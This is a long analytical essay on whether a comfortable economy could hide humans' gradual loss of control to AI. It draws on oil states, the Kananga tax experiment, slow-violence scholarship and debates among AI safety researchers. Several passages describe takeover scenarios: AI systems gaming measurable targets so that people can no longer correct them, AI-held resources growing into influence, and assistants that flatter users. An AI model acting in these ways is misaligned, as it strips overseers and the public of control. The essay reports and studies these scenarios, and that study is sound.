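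Oil's effect also varies from place to place. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political systems of countries that were already democracies. The studies therefore support the view that oil money helps some autocrats stay in power. They offer much less support for the idea that it takes power from citizens who already have it, which is the change that people worried about AI fear.

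### A tax campaign in Kananga

Oil states differ from other states in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much depends on taxes. An experiment can isolate the effect of taxes better. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tried for the first time to collect property tax from ordinary residents. It chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first, and Weigel (2020) reports the results in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and practically none did. Weigel writes on a World Bank blog that the tax was about $2 per household, a typical day's income.

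Only 11.6 per cent of owners in the visited neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Weigel then counted who came to public meetings with officials or handed in a written assessment of the government. People in the visited neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do either, an increase of 31 per cent. Those who took part gave up roughly a day's household income in travel costs and lost time. The difference was still there an average of eight months after the collectors' visits.

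Being on the register made people more likely to take part, and those who paid were no more likely to do so than those who did not. Much of what people said at the meetings was an offer to pay if the government did something first. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about the erosion threatening the neighbourhood, and asked, "so why should we pay?" People can withhold a tax they have not yet paid, and they lack this leverage when oil revenue replaces taxes.

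Weigel also found some evidence for another explanation. The visits showed people that the provincial government existed and could get things done, so it may have seemed more worth talking to. An official who came to the door to hand out money might have had some of the same effect, but no neighbourhood received such a visit. Earlier experiments had used laboratory games, or told survey participants how much of the government's money came from taxes. The ICTD, a tax research centre, describes the combined evidence from these methods as considerable.

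People can attend a meeting and still have little say in what is decided. The experiment also introduced a tax among people who had never dealt with one, whereas a state that grew rich from AI might abolish taxes for people whose families had voted for generations. Those people could keep their habits, parties and courts long after the government stopped needing their money, but no experiment has tested whether they would.

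### When the money runs short

If comfort keeps people quiet, they should make more political demands when the state can no longer afford to keep them comfortable. This sometimes happens. Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for political representation in the 1980s, when foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Kuwait's government raised the price of petrol. The dispute that followed helped bring about an early election in 2016, in which opposition candidates and their allies won nearly half the seats.

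Saudi Arabia went further and had less trouble. It introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but Saudis still do not elect a national parliament. One reason may be that rich oil states can spend savings in bad years and so withdraw benefits slowly. Another is that Saudi Arabia punishes dissent severely. Ross found that the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years, which suggests a third reason. He takes this to mean that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all.

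Pullman's workers went on strike over a sudden loss, but an oil state that can spread the same loss over ten years may never provoke a similar protest. Unlike the Pullman company, it also does not need the labor of the people it disappoints.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, a few people could produce the wealth while everyone else lived on a share of it, which is the central feature of Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. A government could then pay for good services without depending on its citizens' labour, as oil states do. Their history shows that such an arrangement can last. Citizens of Kuwait and its neighbours have had high material welfare but limited political power for more than half a century.

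The oil states give little reason to think that comfort keeps people from seeing who holds power, since Gulf citizens know which family rules them. People whose government relies on AI might find it harder to tell who makes the decisions, because officials could still hold office and elections could still take place, but the oil states do not test that possibility.

Oil states also depend on people far more than an automated state would. Although the Shah of Iran had one of the best-equipped armies in the region, striking oil workers brought exports almost to a halt in the autumn of 1978. His government fell the following February, when the army declared itself neutral. The Shah had not needed the workers' or soldiers' taxes, but he had needed their labor. Machines that pumped the oil and guarded the palace would have removed this remaining source of leverage.

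Other states can give citizens some leverage too. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait's parliament was closed. The exiled emir needed his people's loyalty and help from foreign governments, and he promised to restore parliament. Kuwaitis voted again in 1992. A small state that relied on AI might face the same pressure, but only if its citizens' loyalty still mattered to its defence or its allies.

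In other ways, an AI economy could leave citizens in a stronger position than oil did. Foreigners pay for most of a Gulf state's oil, and the money goes straight to the government. AI profits would probably go first to private companies, some of them abroad, so a government would have to tax those companies and bargain with them. Citizens might benefit from this rivalry, or the government and the companies might bargain with each other without either needing the public.

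Many of the countries that use AI most are established democracies, as Norway was when it found oil in 1969. Norway's experience is encouraging, but it is an incomplete test because the government never stopped needing its citizens. Norwegians went on working and paying high taxes, and fuel exports came to 13 per cent of national output in 1995, about a quarter of Kuwait's share.

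## Slow violence and the visibility of comfortable harm, 2011 to 2026

Pollution is a better comparison than oil wealth in the Gulf states for studying whether comfort hides a loss of control. Gulf citizens know which families rule them, so their history cannot answer that question. People often overlook pollution for years, but it makes some of them ill, and their illness is one of the main ways people discover it. If a comfortable loss of control is harder to notice than pollution, it should lack some of the signs that eventually reveal pollution.

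### Why slow violence is hard to see

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Nixon (2011) asks why toxic waste, the aftermath of wars and other slow disasters get so little attention. Nixon thinks this is partly because people picture violence as a sudden event, such as an explosion, that makes good television. A leaking waste dump may harm people over a wide area decades later, when others have often forgotten the cause.

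Most of the people who suffer are also poor. Scientists seldom study their communities, and outsiders may not treat the residents as credible witnesses. When they complain, companies with money at stake can pay for campaigns that cast doubt on the evidence. Nixon opens his book with a 1991 memo by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". Summers later said the memo was ironic. Nixon reads it as a plan to please environmentalists in rich countries by moving the waste to places they would never see.

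Cahill and Pain (2019), in *Representing Slow Violence and Resistance*, ask who finds such violence slow or invisible. They cite research in Louisiana's "Cancer Alley", an industrial stretch of the Mississippi where many residents see and feel the effects of pollution in their daily lives. Nixon had partly anticipated this point by asking who counts as a witness. Pollution is often hidden from outsiders but not from the people who live with it. A comfortable loss of control would reverse this pattern if the people losing control were the ones who failed to notice.

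### How the harm from Chernobyl came to light

One of Nixon's cases is the nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Much of the harm came years later. Instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television for eighteen days. Nixon argues that the government could have prevented an epidemic of thyroid cancer by handing out iodine pills during that time. The pills fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine, so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. The cancers began to appear in large numbers about four years after the accident.

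Other injuries were harder to trace. A coal miner called Dmytro worked at the site for a month and later developed heart, lung and brain disorders. He called the radiation in his body a "foreign burden". Nobody can tell from one man's heart disease whether radiation caused it, so people like him had to persuade officials that radiation had made them ill.

After independence, Ukraine paid compensation to people it officially recognised as sufferers. Nixon, drawing on research by the anthropologist Adriana Petryna, says the payment might be only $5 a month but could keep a family from starving once prices soared and jobs disappeared in the early 1990s. People learned which symptoms counted, which work in which zones strengthened a claim, and which doctors and officials could speed it up. Some introduced themselves by their official category. The boundaries of the polluted zones kept changing,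 partly for economic reasons.

The official list of sufferers was therefore a poor count of who was ill. Some sick people surely failed to get on it, and healthy people had a strong reason to try. But illness and poverty gave Ukrainians symptoms to show a doctor and a reason to keep asking until somebody looked. Residents who lose control of their town's budget to AI but feel fine have no symptoms to show and no such reason to keep asking.

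### Which signals remain when nobody is hurt

Suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a river, and a village downstream drinks the water and eats the fish. The table compares that village with the invented town that relies on budget software. Both harms happen gradually and make dull news, so neither their pace nor how newsworthy they are explains the differences between the two cases.

| Signal | Polluted river | Delegated town budget |
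|---|---|---|
| Pain | Rashes, then illness, perhaps years later | None while services are good |
| Complaint | From anyone who falls ill or catches fewer fish | Only from people who want a different budget |
| Identifiable victim | A sick child | Perhaps a councillor who finds she can change nothing |
| Legal damages | Medical bills and lost catches, if lawyers can prove the cause | No financial loss to claim for |
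| Official statistics | Water tests and cancer registers, where they exist | Better roads and lower taxes |
| Political demand | Villagers want the discharge to stop | Few votes in paying more for the same services |

Pain makes the biggest difference to whether people notice harm, although it is a less reliable warning than it seems. Nixon points out that the damage chemicals and radiation do inside poor people's bodies often goes undiagnosed. A mother whose child has a rash may blame the soap, but she will probably mention the rash to a neighbour. If the neighbour's child has one too, they may start to wonder about the water. People in the town that is losing control to AI have no symptom to compare.

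Residents can still discover that they have lost control when they want something the software did not plan. Suppose some parents ask for a crossing outside the school, and a councillor tells them that she supports it but that nobody can say what else in the budget would have to change. Those parents have learned something about who runs the town that most of their neighbours never will. A better system makes such moments rarer because it more often plans what residents want before they ask, so they have fewer chances to find out whether they could overrule it.

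It is also hard to point to a victim. Each of the 30,000 residents has lost the same small share of control. Councillors and finance staff have lost more, and they know how to make themselves heard, but a finance officer who warns that towns still need people in her role sounds as if she is protecting her job. On the river, the factory's owners profit while the solvent harms the villagers, who therefore have every reason to expose it. In the town, the residents who have lost control of the budget also benefit from having the library open on Sundays, so they have less reason to object.

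The courts are an uncertain remedy in both cases. The villagers must prove that this factory's solvent caused these illnesses, which may be impossible twenty years later. In Social Text's interview *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon says that those responsible can build forgetting into their economic strategy because they know they will not have to pay. The town's residents have no financial losses to claim, and one of them would have to mind enough to sue. In England, she could ask a judge to decide whether the council had unlawfully handed over its decision, even if she had lost no money. American federal courts generally require the plaintiff to have personally suffered a concrete injury.

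Official statistics can miss even deadly harm. American aircraft sprayed parts of Vietnam with Agent Orange, a defoliant contaminated with dioxin, until the early 1970s. In 2003 a New York Times editorial gave the number of people the United States had killed, or helped to kill, "during our dozen years there". Rob Nixon objects that this leaves out everyone who died from the chemical afterwards. Some three decades after the spraying, the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter reported that residents of Bien Hoa had 135 times as much dioxin in their blood as people in Hanoi, far to the north. The contamination was already there, but detecting it required blood tests.

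A reporter could get evidence of who controls the town's budget with a few phone calls, whereas linking a cancer to a solvent takes a laboratory and years of records. Comfort therefore mainly takes away people's reasons to look for a loss of control, and does little to make one hard to detect.

Politicians have little reason to look either. Nixon says they treat environmental protection as critical but not urgent, because the benefits arrive long after the next election. They have even less reason to keep two accountants who can write a budget by hand, because if nothing goes wrong, the town pays for them every year and never sees a benefit. Still, voters pay for fire brigades and flood defences that most of them will never need, often because they have seen what happened to somebody else. If another town's budget software failed badly, this town might demand a backup.

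Another possibility is to create a signal on purpose. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suggests "strategic friction", which means making people stop and take part at set points in a process. The town's software could be set not to finish a budget until the councillors had made three real choices. The weakness of this idea is that people can click through such stops without thinking, as they do when they click "accept all" on a cookie notice. Friction is more likely to work if the choice takes some effort and the councillors later see what came of it.

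### Berlant's slow death

In 2007, the American cultural theorist Lauren Berlant described a harm that is closer to the comfortable case, because pleasure is part of how it happens. Berlant called it "slow death", and *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013) quotes Berlant's description of it as "the physical wearing out of a population". The wearing out is so constant that it nearly defines how those people live. Social Text's *How Does It Feel?* finds the idea useful because it shifts attention from dramatic moments to the long periods in which people live on in poor health.

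Berlant's main example is obesity among poorer Americans. People whose work exhausts them eat partly for relief, since a meal interrupts the day and lets them drift for a while without planning or improving anything. In some working-class families, food is also one of the few pleasures that parents and children can rely on sharing. Eating this way helps people get through their lives, but it also wears them down.

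Someone who lets an AI system organise her week because she is tired might lose the ability to plan in a similar way. She gets the rest she wanted, and no single week makes her noticeably worse at planning. But slow death eventually causes illness, which a doctor can diagnose. The people Berlant describes were also already tired and short of money, so they were hardly comfortable. Pleasure may delay their pain, whereas a person who forgets how to plan may never feel any.

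*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* argues that Berlant's account patronises the people it describes by presenting the poor as products of their surroundings and richer people as making choices. The account avoids saying that the poor should know better, but only by suggesting that nobody could expect them to.

The essay also questions the facts behind such accounts. In 2008 Los Angeles restricted new fast-food restaurants in a mainly Black and Latino part of the city, and many council members who voted on the measure cited obesity in its favor. Roland Sturm and Deborah Cohen then found that South Los Angeles had a lower density of fast-food restaurants than the richer, whiter west of the city. The council had misjudged the surroundings it was trying to protect people from. Anyone who thinks that contented users of AI are wearing themselves down could make the same mistake, so they need to show that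 the harm is happening before they explain why the users haven't noticed it.

*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* opens with the Pixar film *Wall-E* (2008), in which people live on a spaceship where robots do everything for them. They are cheerful and don't realize how dependent they are. The film shows their dependence by making them so fat and weak-boned that they can hardly move. The essay reasonably objects to this use of fat bodies. But without it the passengers would just look happy, and it is hard to see how else the film could have made what they had lost obvious at a glance.

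### Whether people have already noticed

The people who could lose control to AI include judges, executives, journalists and legislators, who are used to being listened to. Many also have professional reasons to watch who makes decisions. A judge would almost certainly notice when software starts to draft her judgments. Researchers also study AI systems far more closely than anyone studied the villages Nixon writes about. In these respects, a comfortable loss of control should be easier to see than pollution in a poor district. This is a serious objection to the claim that comfort hides the loss, but these people will report it only if they think there is something to report.

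Many Americans are worried too. When the Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in August 2024, 55 per cent said they wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. So did 57 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed, which suggests that the wish does not come from a lack of knowledge about the technology. By June 2025 the figure for the public was about six in ten. Half of the respondents in that survey said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and one in ten were more excited than concerned. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

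These results rule out any simple theory that comfortable people do not worry about AI, but they do not show that comfort makes people worry more. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50 per cent of Americans but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, although both countries are rich and use it heavily.

However, worrying about AI is different from noticing a particular loss of control. To notice one, a person would have to be able to name a decision and say who used to make it and who or what makes it now. Pew did not ask for any of this in its question about control. A person might say yes because she wants to turn off the AI summaries on her phone, or because she fears that software will reject her job application, while having no idea whether her council can still write a budget.

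A fairer test would ask the same questions of residents in two similar towns, one with a working finance office and one without. If people in both towns were equally worried, their worry would not be a response to the loss. If those without a finance office were more worried, or could say what had changed, they would have noticed the loss despite their comfort. General worry could still be useful, because worried people are more likely to check whether they have lost something.

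The press had taken up the subject by late 2026. CBS News explained gradual disempowerment under a headline written for readers who had never heard of it. It quoted Jay Chooi, the founder of Robocurve, a company that tracks what AI-driven robots can do. Chooi called gradual disempowerment his top worry and said it was "not in the mainstream consciousness" that AI could take over just by automating everything. He was giving his impression, not citing a survey, and coverage like this makes the idea better known.

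But CBS News illustrated the idea with mass layoffs instead of comfortable harm. In its example, a hammer manufacturer dismisses all its workers because a competitor has switched to robots, and then every other company has to do the same. Those workers would notice at once, as Pullman's did when their pay fell. A reader alarmed by the article might well be thinking about her job, and would then be more likely to support a tax on robots than two accountants at the town hall.

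### Whether "violence" is the right word

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies Nixon's term directly to AI. Sue Anne Teo argues that AI does gradual damage at three levels:

- Individuals are less and less able to understand the harm that AI systems do to them or to hold anyone responsible for it.
- The reasoning behind rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought begins to unravel.
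- Even human dignity, the broad idea on which human rights rest, cannot deal with some of the new problems.

At the first level, people may suffer in ways they can feel. A man whose bank refuses him a loan knows he was refused, even if he cannot find out why an AI system scored him badly. He is like the Ukrainian miner, who had symptoms but could not easily prove their cause. Teo is right that this weakens human rights, which exist partly so that an individual can challenge someone much more powerful. The comfortable case differs because nobody has refused the town's residents anything.

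The other two levels concern damage to ideas. For instance, a right to privacy might be based on the assumption that people can choose what to reveal, and it would protect them less if software could infer from their shopping that they were ill. That would be a serious problem for the law, but a legal framework cannot suffer, so calling its decline violence makes sense only if the decline harms people.

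The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had already used the word "violence" this broadly. In 1969 he introduced the term "structural violence" for harm that social arrangements cause without any one attacker, such as the extra illness caused by unequal health care. He counted as violence anything that kept people's physical or mental lives below what they could have been. Nixon shares Galtung's concern with hidden harm but finds his account too static, and puts more weight on how damage develops over time.

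By Galtung's definition, residents who could have learned to run their town but never get the chance might be victims of violence, however content they are. But a dull school would also count as violence, and so perhaps would a safe, well-paid job that never challenges anyone. Applying the definition also requires deciding which possible lives count, since the town's software may keep people from learning to manage budgets while giving them more time to learn the piano.

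Nixon uses the word more narrowly in practice, because nearly all his examples involve serious suffering. The one closest to a pure loss of control is domestic abuse, where he writes that "a locked door can be a weapon". A woman behind a locked door may have no bruises, so outsiders may not believe her. But she knows that she cannot get out, and she minds, unlike residents who cheerfully approve a budget each spring.

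The best reason to call the decline violence anyway is that the word might make people pay attention. Nixon wants stories dramatic enough to arouse the public, and "a decline in the council's capacity to prepare a budget" is not dramatic. But calling it violence assumes that it has harmed people, which is the point in dispute. It also suggests a perpetrator, whereas the town chose its software and may have been glad of it. The word would fit better if a supplier deliberately made a town dependent and then cut off its services to force up the price, because people would then go without things they needed. Until something like that happens, a resident who is told that her newly mended road is part of an act of violence will probably stop listening before anyone explains the decline in the finance office.

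## Forecasts of prosperity with shrinking human influence, 2019 to 2026

The invented town could still hire an accountant from a neighbouring town. Since 2019, several AI researchers have described how whole countries might end up in the town's position at the same time, with nobody left to hire from. Nobody can check these forecasts against events yet, but critics have examined in detail whether each step follows from the one before.

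### Christiano and Russell in 2019

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the familiar problem that measurable results are easier to get than the results people want. A police force can lower its crime figures by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. An AI system trained to reduce the number of reports may well discourage reporting. He expected people to notice and correct such faults for a while, but to lose the ability to correct them as AI systems took over more of society and became harder to understand, even though the figures still looked good.

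In the comments on his post, Christiano imagined engineers training AI systems to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine long after things had gone wrong. A viewer checking whether robots were killing anyone would see that they weren't, but the real problem would lie in facts too complicated for her to follow.

Christiano also thought that this stage could be short, with a robot takeover perhaps a year later, and that people would more likely than not avoid the catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that the halfway stage was unstable because people who had fairly trustworthy AI would use it at once to build better AI, and people who could no longer correct their systems would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, a long, comfortable decline may never happen.

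Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a different worry, which he called enfeeblement, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Civilisation has lasted only because each generation taught the next what it knew, an effort Russell put at about a trillion person-years so far. Once machines can both store and use that knowledge, people have much less reason to learn it. He mentioned Forster's story and *Wall-E* as depictions of the result. This could happen even if machines did exactly what people asked, so better engineering would not solve the problem. Russell thought people would have to decide, as a culture, that they wanted to stay capable.

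### Why institutions serve people

*Position*, the machine learning conference version of a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), explains why economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests today. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because institutions need people to do the work and so have to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate.

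A company has to pay enough to attract workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. A government needs clerks to process its orders and soldiers to carry them out, and either group can refuse. These dependencies protect people even in countries where nobody can vote, though nobody designed them as safeguards. The Pullman company, for example, could keep its shops shut for months but still needed workers to make sleeping cars.

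AI that does the work better or more cheaply directly removes the implicit protection people get from being needed as workers. The explicit means of control weaken more slowly. People can still vote, but they may need AI to explain what a law would do, and officials no longer have to worry about strikes as well as elections. People can still choose what to buy, but companies care less about those choices when most of their revenue comes from elsewhere.

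People can lose influence even if no AI system seeks power, because each company or ministry replaces them to avoid falling behind its rivals. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer and programmer, similarly expects AI to erode democracy gradually, even if the technology works as intended and makes people materially better off.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss relative when people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, and absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs or protect themselves.

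| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than before but decide on a shrinking part of what the economy does | People cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them |
| Culture | AI systems make most of what people read and watch, and people enjoy it | Ideas that are bad for people spread, and people can no longer resist them |
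| State | Services are good and elections go on, but officials follow advice they cannot judge | The state treats people as a cost or a security risk |

The argument about culture is the least familiar. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would have declined along with those beliefs. This limited how harmful a culture could become. If machines do the work and also produce the books, films and conversation, a culture that is bad for people can survive without depending on them.

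Kulveit and colleagues also think the losses reinforce each other. Whoever has the money can pay for campaigns and media, the media influence how people vote, and voters and officials decide who may own what. A tax on AI profits might restore people's share of income, for example, but only if the state that collects it still answers to them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to mask much of the loss of human influence. People who worry about a new technology are usually told that earlier ones made people better off, and during relative disempowerment that reply would seem correct every year. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines still needed people to run them, so the gains had to reach people. They forecast that people could keep benefiting for some time after they are no longer needed to run the machines.

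### Twice as rich with a fifth of the share

An example with made-up numbers shows how people can gain and lose at once. An economy produces 100 in its first year. Households decide how to spend 70 of it, while AI systems that run companies control the other 30 and spend it on factories and data centres. Twenty-five years later, with the same prices and population, output is 1,000. Households now decide how to spend 140, and AI systems control the other 860.

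People are twice as rich, but the share of spending they direct has fallen from 70 per cent to 14. Their own spending has grown by 2.8 per cent a year, which would be strong growth for most rich countries, and no one's spending has fallen in any year. Their share has shrunk because output has grown faster, by 9.6 per cent a year.

| Official statistic | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | A tenfold rise |
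| Household spending per person | A doubling |
| Poverty | Probably a fall |
| Unemployment | Perhaps no change, since people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed |
| Wages as a share of national income | A fall, if AI does the work |
| Household spending as a share of GDP | A fall from 70 per cent to 14 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | A rise from 30 per cent to 86 |

So figures that governments already publish could show the change very clearly. Prosperity would hide it only from people who look at levels, such as income per person, and ignore shares. Most voters and many politicians probably do that, but an economist would be unlikely to miss an investment share of 86 per cent.

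A low share of household spending in GDP does not necessarily mean that people have lost influence. In China the share is only about 40 per cent because the country invests so much. Wages could also fall to almost nothing while people lived on dividends and made every decision themselves. Equally, household spending could remain high while people lost influence. If AI assistants did the shopping and their owners never looked at the bill, the share would stay at 70 per cent while people decided much less. These statistics record only whose money it was, so the measures proposed in 2026 would have to record who or what chose how to spend it.

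### From a smaller share to real hardship

The people in the illustration have lost influence, but they have twice as much to spend. They would become poor only if AI-run companies were buying the same scarce things. Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and households and AI-run companies each spend a tenth of their money on land. In the first year, households contribute 7 of the 10 units of money spent on land and get 70 plots. In the final year, they contribute 14 of 100 units and get 14 plots. They get less land because its price has risen tenfold while their income has only doubled.

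Cheap AI-made goods would not help with this, because nobody can make more land. But the result depends on machines needing land as much as people do. If data centres can be built in deserts or at sea, food and housing might stay cheap. Energy is scarce today, but an economy ten times as large would presumably produce much more of it. A government that still answered to its voters could also reserve farmland for them.

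The step from relative to absolute disempowerment matters because Kulveit and colleagues predict an existential catastrophe, a lasting ruin of humanity's prospects. A permanent loss of influence might count as one even if everybody lived well, but readers who care only about how people's lives go will agree that it is a catastrophe only if disempowerment becomes absolute.

The most detailed doubts about this came from other AI safety researchers. In a LessWrong comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Fabien Roger said he found no plausible story in which everyone loses out, including shareholders and politicians. He asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's main authors, was sympathetic to many of Roger's points and said he cared about gradual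 disempowerment partly because it would make a sudden AI takeover more likely.

Roger's point about the politician is a good objection to the idea that comfort would hide the whole process. People notice when they go hungry, as Pullman's workers did. Comfort could hide only the earlier stage, when people are losing the means to resist later hardship. The forecast therefore depends on people losing those means before they lose their comfort, and nobody has shown that this is the likely order.

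### Whether owning the capital is enough

Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if people own the machines, they will receive the income from them. Wages would disappear, but people would still own companies, land and shares, and very capable AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems received any income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. On this view, at least those who own enough would not lose control.

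In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within a century or two because the new wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, since much of the growth was in new businesses that started small and expanded with their own profits.

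One reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that most noble families had dropped out of the landowning class altogether. The families that kept their money are a fair example of relative disempowerment, because they live very well but no longer run their countries.

Millidge also argues that owners would lose their share even if only 1 per cent of the value they create leaked to AI systems in each round of growth, because the losses compound. He is right that their share would fall, but how fast it falls depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with all the capital, all capital earns the same return, and everyone reinvests everything. If a fraction λ of people's gains leaks to AI systems, people's share is G^(−λ) once the economy has grown by a factor of G.

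| Part of people's gains that leaks | People's share after tenfold growth | People's share after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% |

A leak of 1 per cent is therefore harmless for a very long time. For people's share to fall by four-fifths during tenfold growth, as in the illustration, about 70 per cent of their gains would have to leak. Millidge thinks established owners today keep less than half of the value from new growth, which would put the leak above 50 per cent. But the rest currently goes to other people, such as founders and workers, so this leak would reduce humanity's share only if AI systems could keep what they earn.

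Davidson saw no reason why competition would lead to that, since an owner can let her AI systems earn as much as possible without supervision and still collect the profits. Douglas disagreed and expected Roger's assumption about rights for AI systems to fail first.

The formula also assumes that people save as much as machines do. Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems that do not share human aims hold 1 per cent of the resources and spend all of them on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI systems might then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. People who live comfortably on their dividends also spend money they could have used to gain influence, so that spending would account for part of their declining share.

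Owners may also keep their share of the money without deciding much. Millidge points out that shareholders know little about what goes on inside a company and managers make most of the decisions. If AI managers worked faster than anyone could follow, people might permanently lose control while still owning everything on paper. Douglas admitted that he had very little idea what his own shares were doing and suspected that many chief executives do not understand most of what goes on in their companies. Roger agreed, but he saw no great gap between what shareholders want and what companies do. However, he is describing good returns, and shareholders have control only if they could replace the managers or make them change course.

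Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that even the returns depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. It descends from officials who collected customs in about the thirteenth century for the king, who could decide what to collect and spend the money. It still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer has a say. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so nothing new would be at risk. But the state currently also depends on the owners and their workers, and AI might change that dependence.

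Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave way more peacefully, with those examples in mind. This history fits a violent takeover better than a comfortable decline, although it also shows that monarchs can keep their title for centuries after losing their power.

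The objection also applies to fewer people than it seems to. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he expects economic power to become very concentrated. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay that Scott Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), predicts that AI investment advisers would earn everyone the same return, leaving each person's share of wealth permanently fixed. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect the wealth gap to widen. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

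Someone who owns nothing when the machines take over would have no control on either view. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI and require them to invest it and live only on the interest. This income would be an improvement on a benefit cheque because it would not depend on a yearly vote, but a later government could still take the money back.

### Whether AI could speak for everyone

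People might also keep control through AI systems that represent them. Davidson thought that many of the problems in the paper could be solved if everyone had an AI that actively defended their political interests. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its owner that clause 412 would take away her right to appeal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more general form of this argument in reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He doubted that the kind of failure the paper describes could happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what they intend, which researchers call solving alignment. He still worried that a few people would use such systems to seize power.

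Like the argument about capital, this one denies that people lose control. A person who never reads a bill but can successfully oppose it through her AI still makes the decision, even though she has delegated the work.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn about this. He thought people could ask their AIs what was going to happen and, if the answer was bad, ask what to do about it. But an AI that follows people's wishes will not make them wiser. If someone does not want to upset the status quo or question her beliefs, an obedient assistant will not push her to, even if she ends up miserable. Developers could build assistants that push people to think again, but Byrnes pointed out that these would manipulate their users by design.

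Comfort makes this problem worse, because a contented person has little reason to ask her AI whether she is losing control, and an assistant that raises the subject every morning will annoy her. Davidson made a similar argument when he tried to build the strongest case against his own view. Companies might stop selling AI that tells people unwelcome truths, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that a market would suppress every warning, since an AI that has to be accurate about things people can check will probably be fairly accurate about the rest.

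Kulveit's main reply was that someone has to specify whom the AI serves. If the AI systems in a government department serve the department, the minister signs what they produce, as the invented town's council does. If they serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson wondered why the people in charge would not foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. He found it hard to imagine Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of a few AI companies all losing power when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and agree to stop it.

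Davidson's question is strong, but it concerns a few dozen of the most powerful people in the world. If they keep control and everyone else loses it, nearly all of humanity is still disempowered. Davidson accepts this and calls it concentration of power. He guessed that everyone losing control even though alignment works was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI. Another commenter put the chance of "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" at around 40 per cent. The two guesses are compatible because the 40 per cent includes the outcome Davidson considers more likely.

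### Whether customers would keep companies in line

Companies that compete have to please their customers, and AI should make them better at it. Nobody in this debate makes quite that argument, but Davidson makes a similar one about culture. Even if AI systems produce nearly everything people watch and read, people with money will decide what sells. People who let an addictive app ruin their lives will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who choose more carefully and do well.

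In the illustration, households with 140 to spend are better customers than they were with 70, and companies that sell to them will probably serve them well. But households decide only what they buy, so competition for their 14 per cent gives them no say over the other 86. This is therefore mostly an argument that people won't be harmed, and it doesn't show that they will keep control.

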